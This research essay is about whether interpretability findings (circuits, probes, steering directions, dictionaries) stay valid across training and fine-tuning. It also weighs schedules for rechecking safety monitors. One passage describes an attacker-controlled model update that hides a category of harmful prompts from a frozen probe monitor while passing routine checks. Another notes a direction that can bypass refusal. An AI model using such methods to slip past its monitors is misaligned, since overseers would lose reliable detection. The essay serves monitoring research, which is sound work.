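In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues followed the circuits for four simple tasks through the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion weights. At each checkpoint, they scored every connection in the network and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80 per cent of the model's performance when they corrupted the rest.

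The task the researchers studied most closely was completing "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The fully trained 160-million-parameter model does this in three steps.

1. Induction heads detect that "John" has already appeared.
2. A second group of heads passes this on, which steers later heads away from "John".
3. Name-mover heads copy "Mary" to the output, while copy-suppression heads lower the score of the repeated name.

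The heads that carry out these steps changed during training. Head 6 in layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens (near step 2,000) and abruptly stopped acting as one at about 30 billion (near step 14,000). On another task, a head in layer 5 that predicted the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday", lost that role late in training as a head in layer 11 was gaining it.

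Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm had changed too. For each step of the algorithm, they ablated the heads responsible and divided the effect by the effect of ablating everything that could have contributed to that step. The share was generally above 50 per cent, and above 70 per cent for the last step. It stayed stable once the circuit had formed, even when heads swapped roles. A description of the algorithm written at training step 10,000 would therefore still be right at the end of training, but a monitor attached to head 6 in layer 4 would have stopped working.

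This is encouraging for anyone who studies algorithms, though the study used tasks easy enough for small models, tested only one model family, and did not cover fine-tuning. Circuits in larger models kept more of the same components between checkpoints, but on a task about gendered pronouns the components could change substantially even late in training. He and colleagues add that head scores calculated through the readout can change because the readout has changed, which matters most early in training.

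### Probes can fail while the concept survives

Probes are usually scored by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) trained probes for four safety-related concepts on two chat models, froze the probes, and tested them after 12 kinds of model update. Quantization, which stores the weights less precisely, lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in under 4 per cent of tests. Fine-tuning with small adapters caused a drop that large in 43 to 54 per cent.

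The damage also depended on the concept. Probes for private information had such a drop in 57 per cent of tests, compared with 8 per cent for probes that separate harmful requests from harmless ones that sound harmful. The harmful-request probes mostly kept working even when the fine-tuning was meant to change refusals, so retraining a behaviour does not necessarily damage the related probe.

In most of these failures the model had re-encoded the concept. New probes that Duan fitted to the updated models recovered a median of 98 per cent of the lost performance. In a further test, a linear map from the new activations to the old ones, which needs no labels, repaired all 111 damaged probes. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found the same thing in models that were still training. Probe performance fell to near chance within 1,500 steps, and a similar map restored it in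 all nine cases. Rotation alone recovered only about half of the loss, so the activations had also changed in other ways.

The result was less clear for reinforcement learning. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) used a probe to read which of several tasks a prompt had assigned to a name. As a seven-billion-parameter OLMo model trained on a reward for code, the accuracy of a probe that was kept fixed fell from 0.864 to 0.714. Accuracy still fell to 0.792 when the probe was refitted at each checkpoint, so nearly half of the loss remained, perhaps because the assignment itself had become harder to read. Ravulapalli and Chadha have not yet released everything needed to reproduce their results.

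Some probes last much longer. In *Fast and Accurate Probing of In-Training LLMs' Downstream Performances* (2026), a probe trained at step 400,000 of the open model Apertus-8B to predict its benchmark performance still had an AUC of 0.74 at step 2,627,000. The AUC of another type of probe in the study fell from 0.67 to 0.56 when the researchers applied it to later checkpoints. A probe's design can therefore matter as much as how long the model has trained since the probe was fitted.

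Even a stable AUC does not guarantee that a monitor still works. Suppose harmless prompts have normally distributed scores with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a developer sets the alarm at 2.33 so that it flags 1 per cent of them. If an update raises every prompt's score by 1.3, the ranking and the AUC stay the same, but the monitor now flags about 15 per cent of harmless prompts.

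Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, measured almost exactly this in one public model update, where the false-alarm rate rose from 1.01 to 15.12 per cent. The rate at least doubled in 10 of their 18 main tests and fell by at least half in one. The AUC never changed by more than 0.006. Resetting the threshold using stored harmless prompts corrected the false-alarm rate in all nine tests of the study's first phase.

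### Steering directions and dictionaries

To steer a model, researchers add a direction to its activations, often one taken from a probe. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) found that the best direction for detecting a concept differed from the best one for changing it in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept. Steering worked better with directions closer to the mean difference, which is the average activation when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent. Detection also transferred between models better than steering did. After a linear map, probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of their above-chance performance, and in 11 of 12 pairs of models the mean difference kept a smaller share of its steering effect. These models came from different families, which is a harder case than two checkpoints of one model, but a probe passing its recheck is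 clearly weak evidence that steering still works.

Steering directions transfer partially between models in the same family. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) reports that vectors trained to improve fine-tuned models' performance at mathematics gave the corresponding base models 28 to 74 per cent of the gain from vectors trained on the base models themselves. *Base LLMs refuse too* found that a direction taken from the chat model could induce or bypass refusal in the base versions of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2. In LLaMA 1, whose training data predate ChatGPT, chat training seemed to add different refusal mechanisms.

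Negative results can go out of date too. Ravulapalli and Chadha tried to correct a Pythia model's errors by pushing its activations towards the right answer. This corrected 9 of 324 errors at step 1,000 and 239 of 298 at step 8,000. A conclusion at step 1,000 that the model could not be steered on this task would have been wrong by step 8,000.

Sparse autoencoders seem to transfer better across fine-tuning than across pretraining, where a dictionary trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones. OpenAI relied on this transfer in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which used a dictionary of 2.1 million features from the GPT-4o base model to study post-trained versions. Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues argue in *Feature Drift* that such dictionaries transfer because the features remain relevant, although fine-tuning changes when and how strongly they fire. If so,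 a dictionary may still be usable after its labels have become inaccurate.

A dictionary can also have a good overall score and still reconstruct an important feature inaccurately. In *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), dictionaries from the base and chat versions of Gemma led to similar losses. But the base dictionary reconstructed the refusal direction with a cosine similarity of 0.86 (an error of about 31 degrees), compared with 0.98 (about 11 degrees) for the chat dictionary. Someone who monitors refusal should therefore check how well a dictionary reconstructs that direction, as well as the average loss.

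### What a probe can read and what the model uses

All these probe tests measure whether a concept is readable. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, show why this is not enough to establish that the model uses the concept. They trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer to close nested brackets. Probes could read how deeply a bracket was nested and how far apart two brackets were in the nesting structure. The second layer's head also attended almost entirely to the bracket that had to be closed next.

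On harder versions of the task, removing the directions for depth did not reduce accuracy. Blocking the head's attention to the right bracket lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by 97 percentage points, while blocking its attention to a random position lowered it by 1.4 points. But other interventions suggested that depth and distance help the head find the right bracket. An ablation may therefore have no effect only because the researcher removed the concept in the wrong place.

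Repeating a probe can also miss later changes in a model, because probing accuracy can level off early in training. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026), probes for moral content in a one-billion-parameter OLMo model reached high accuracy within about 4,000 steps, but the measured fragility of the probed representation kept changing after that.

### An invented example

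Suppose a coding agent represents whether it has finished the user's task, and a developer wants to know if this representation still works after more training. The developer uses a probe that scores activations along the difference between the mean activations for finished and unfinished tasks. The numbers below are invented.

At checkpoint A the probe is 95 per cent accurate, against 50 per cent for guessing. The agent stops after 90 per cent of finished tasks. Removing the probe's direction lowers this by 30 points, to 60 per cent, while removing a random direction lowers it by 1 point. Two probes fitted to separate halves of the data have a cosine of 0.95, so a cosine near 0.95 between the probes from checkpoints A and B would mean the direction had not detectably turned.

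At B, the developer tests the old probe, fits a new one, compares their directions and removes each direction in turn. When the agent finishes a task, it still stops 90 per cent of the time.

| Possible result at B | Old probe | New probe | Cosine | Effect of old direction | Effect of new direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94% | 95% | 0.95 | 29 points | 30 points |
| Scores shifted | 70% | 95% | 0.95 | 29 | 30 |
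| Partly turned | 85% | 95% | 0.60 | 14 | 30 |
| Re-encoded | 54% | 95% | 0.08 | 1 | 30 |
| Readable, no measured use | 94% | 95% | 0.94 | 1 | 1 |
| No longer readable | 52% | 54% | 0.05 | 1 | 1 |

If only the scores have shifted, resetting the threshold is enough. If the direction has turned, partly or completely, the developer needs a new probe or a map from the new activations back to the old ones, but the earlier account of what the concept does still holds.

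"Readable, no measured use" is the most dangerous result, because a developer who rechecks only the probe's accuracy would miss the problem. The agent still stops at the right time, so another mechanism may have replaced the old one, as happened in some of the small transformers. It is also possible that a backup takes over when the developer removes the direction, or that the agent uses the concept at an earlier layer. The developer has to look for a new mechanism before deciding. Until then, the probe can detect that the task is finished, but it is poor evidence of why the agent stopped, and steering along its direction will not work.

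In the last row, the concept may have disappeared or taken a form that a linear probe cannot detect. Since the agent still stops correctly, something in the network must carry equivalent information, and the whole finding needs repeating.

The comparison is only as reliable as the original probe. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) describes training probes on three of four subject areas and testing them on the fourth, which is a sensible check before applying the frozen probes to fine-tuned models.

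### Rechecking on a timetable

The full set of tests in the example takes too much compute to run at every checkpoint, so a developer needs a rule for when to run them. One advantage of a fixed timetable is that it doesn't depend on any theory of how networks develop. If the developer rechecks every 1,000 steps and the tests are sound, any failure will be noticed within 1,000 steps.

However, the right interval between checks is hard to choose. Dingeto's probes were useless within 1,500 steps, so a recheck every 10,000 steps would have left them wrong most of the time. The probe on Apertus-8B lasted more than two million steps. Pythia's features change fastest early in training, which favours frequent checks at the start and fewer later, but such a schedule could easily be slow to catch a late change like the loss of a name-mover head.

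After pretraining, the number of training steps is an even worse guide to when a finding should be repeated, because a short fine-tuning run can do more to invalidate it than a long stretch of ordinary training. Duan recommends rechecking probes after any fine-tuning and spot-checking them after quantization. A timetable should include every such change, however few steps it takes.

### Rechecking at stage boundaries

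Stage boundaries are attractive mainly because they could reveal changes nobody had thought to test for, such as the switch in the list-sorting model that left its accuracy intact. Such a warning would be especially useful for findings that take a lot of work to check, such as a detailed account of a circuit.

But checking only at stage boundaries can miss the most common way probes fail, because a model can re-encode a concept without changing its LLC. It can also miss small circuits, and a boundary can come long after a circuit has begun to form, as it did with the induction heads in the two-layer language model. That model had no boundary in the last two-thirds of its training, so repeating a finding only at boundaries would not have caught a failure during that period.

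Stage boundaries are also likely to produce false alarms. Some, such as the early one in the one-layer model, have no known cause, and others may depend on the sampling settings. Even a real boundary usually affects only some of the model's concepts. For example, the formation of an induction circuit gives little reason to doubt a probe for private information.

A pause in the LLC may still be a good time to measure. Large changes have probably slowed by then, so measurements at nearby checkpoints should agree better and make a cleaner baseline for later comparisons. While a structure is forming, results can differ between neighbouring checkpoints, and a researcher may describe a mechanism that exists only briefly. Later training can still change a result measured during a pause. The multigram head, for example, changed roles after the boundary at step 8,500.

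### Rechecking when a cheap test fails

A more direct approach is to run a small test of the finding itself after every update and repeat the full study only if the test fails. Shire and Kim's version for monitors uses the harmless prompts that originally set the monitor's threshold. The developer runs them through the new model and uses the mean and standard deviation of their scores to estimate how many harmless prompts now exceed the threshold. In the first phase of their study, this test caught 92 per cent of the cases in which the false-alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, compared with 2 per cent for a rule based on the AUC. The test also correctly passed 90 per cent of the other cases.

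That comparison also shows that the choice of test matters. A monitor should be tested at its working threshold, a steering direction by steering with it, and a circuit by ablating its heads. General performance is a poor substitute for these tests. *When Meanings Meet* (Körner, Müller-Eberstein and colleagues, 2026) found that some apparent gains in a model's translations during training came from changes in behaviour, such as translating a word it had previously copied, rather than from better translation ability.

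Quick tests can also miss failures on examples they don't include. Shire and Kim simulated an attacker who controls the update and tries to hide one category of harmful prompts from the monitor. For one of three categories, the attack succeeded in three of five runs without triggering either the AUC rule or Shire and Kim's own check. A test on labelled harmful prompts from all three categories caught it. No test of an existing finding can reveal a new concept that the developer has never looked for.

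On present evidence, a quick test after every update should be the default, because it measures what the developer relies on. Full rechecks on a schedule, and after every change of training method, would limit how long a failure missed by the quick test could go unnoticed. Duan's method for predicting which probes an update will damage could help decide which to recheck first. Developers who already have an LLC curve could also recheck at stage boundaries, but a curve that shows no boundary is no reason to skip a recheck.

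### Testing boundaries against a timetable

Duan compared types of update but did not estimate the LLC, so those results cannot show whether stage boundaries predict failures. An experiment on small language models could test this.

1. Train several models from different random seeds, saving a checkpoint every 100 steps, and then fine-tune each one.
2. Choose about a hundred findings of different kinds, including probes, features, steering directions and circuits. Decide in advance what counts as failure, such as a fall of 0.05 in AUC or the loss of half the causal effect.
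3. Establish each finding at several checkpoints and test it at every later one, which gives the step at which it fails.
4. Have a separate team mark the boundaries without seeing these results, using only the checkpoints that would have existed at the time and several sampling settings. During fine-tuning, they should use divergence from each checkpoint's own predictions in place of the training loss.
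5. Give every policy the same number of rechecks and add up how many steps each failed finding would have stayed in use.

The timetables should include one with equal gaps in steps and one with equal gaps in the logarithm of the step. The experiment also needs copies of the boundary list shifted to other times, which keep the spacing of the boundaries but break any link with what the model was learning. He et al. used shifts of this kind to test whether several measures of change in the readout peaked together by chance.

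This example of the scoring uses the four boundaries in the two-layer language model, at steps 900, 6,500, 8,500 and 17,000, and a timetable with rechecks at steps 10,000, 20,000, 30,000 and 40,000. The steps at which the four findings below fail are invented.

| Finding fails at step | Delay with boundaries | Delay with timetable |
|---|---|---|
| 7,000 | 1,500 | 3,000 |
| 8,000 | 500 | 2,000 |
| 15,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
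| 25,000 | 25,000 (not caught by the end) | 5,000 |
| Total | 29,000 | 15,000 |

Checking at stage boundaries detects three of the four failures sooner but does worse overall, because no boundary comes after step 17,000. The calculation also slightly overstates how well this approach works, since it ignores the delay in recognising a plateau.

If real boundaries produced shorter delays than both timetables and the shifted copies, and did so again in new runs, developers would have a good reason to recheck findings at those boundaries. If the shifted copies did equally well, the boundaries would be no better than arbitrary times for rechecking, even if they mark real events in training.
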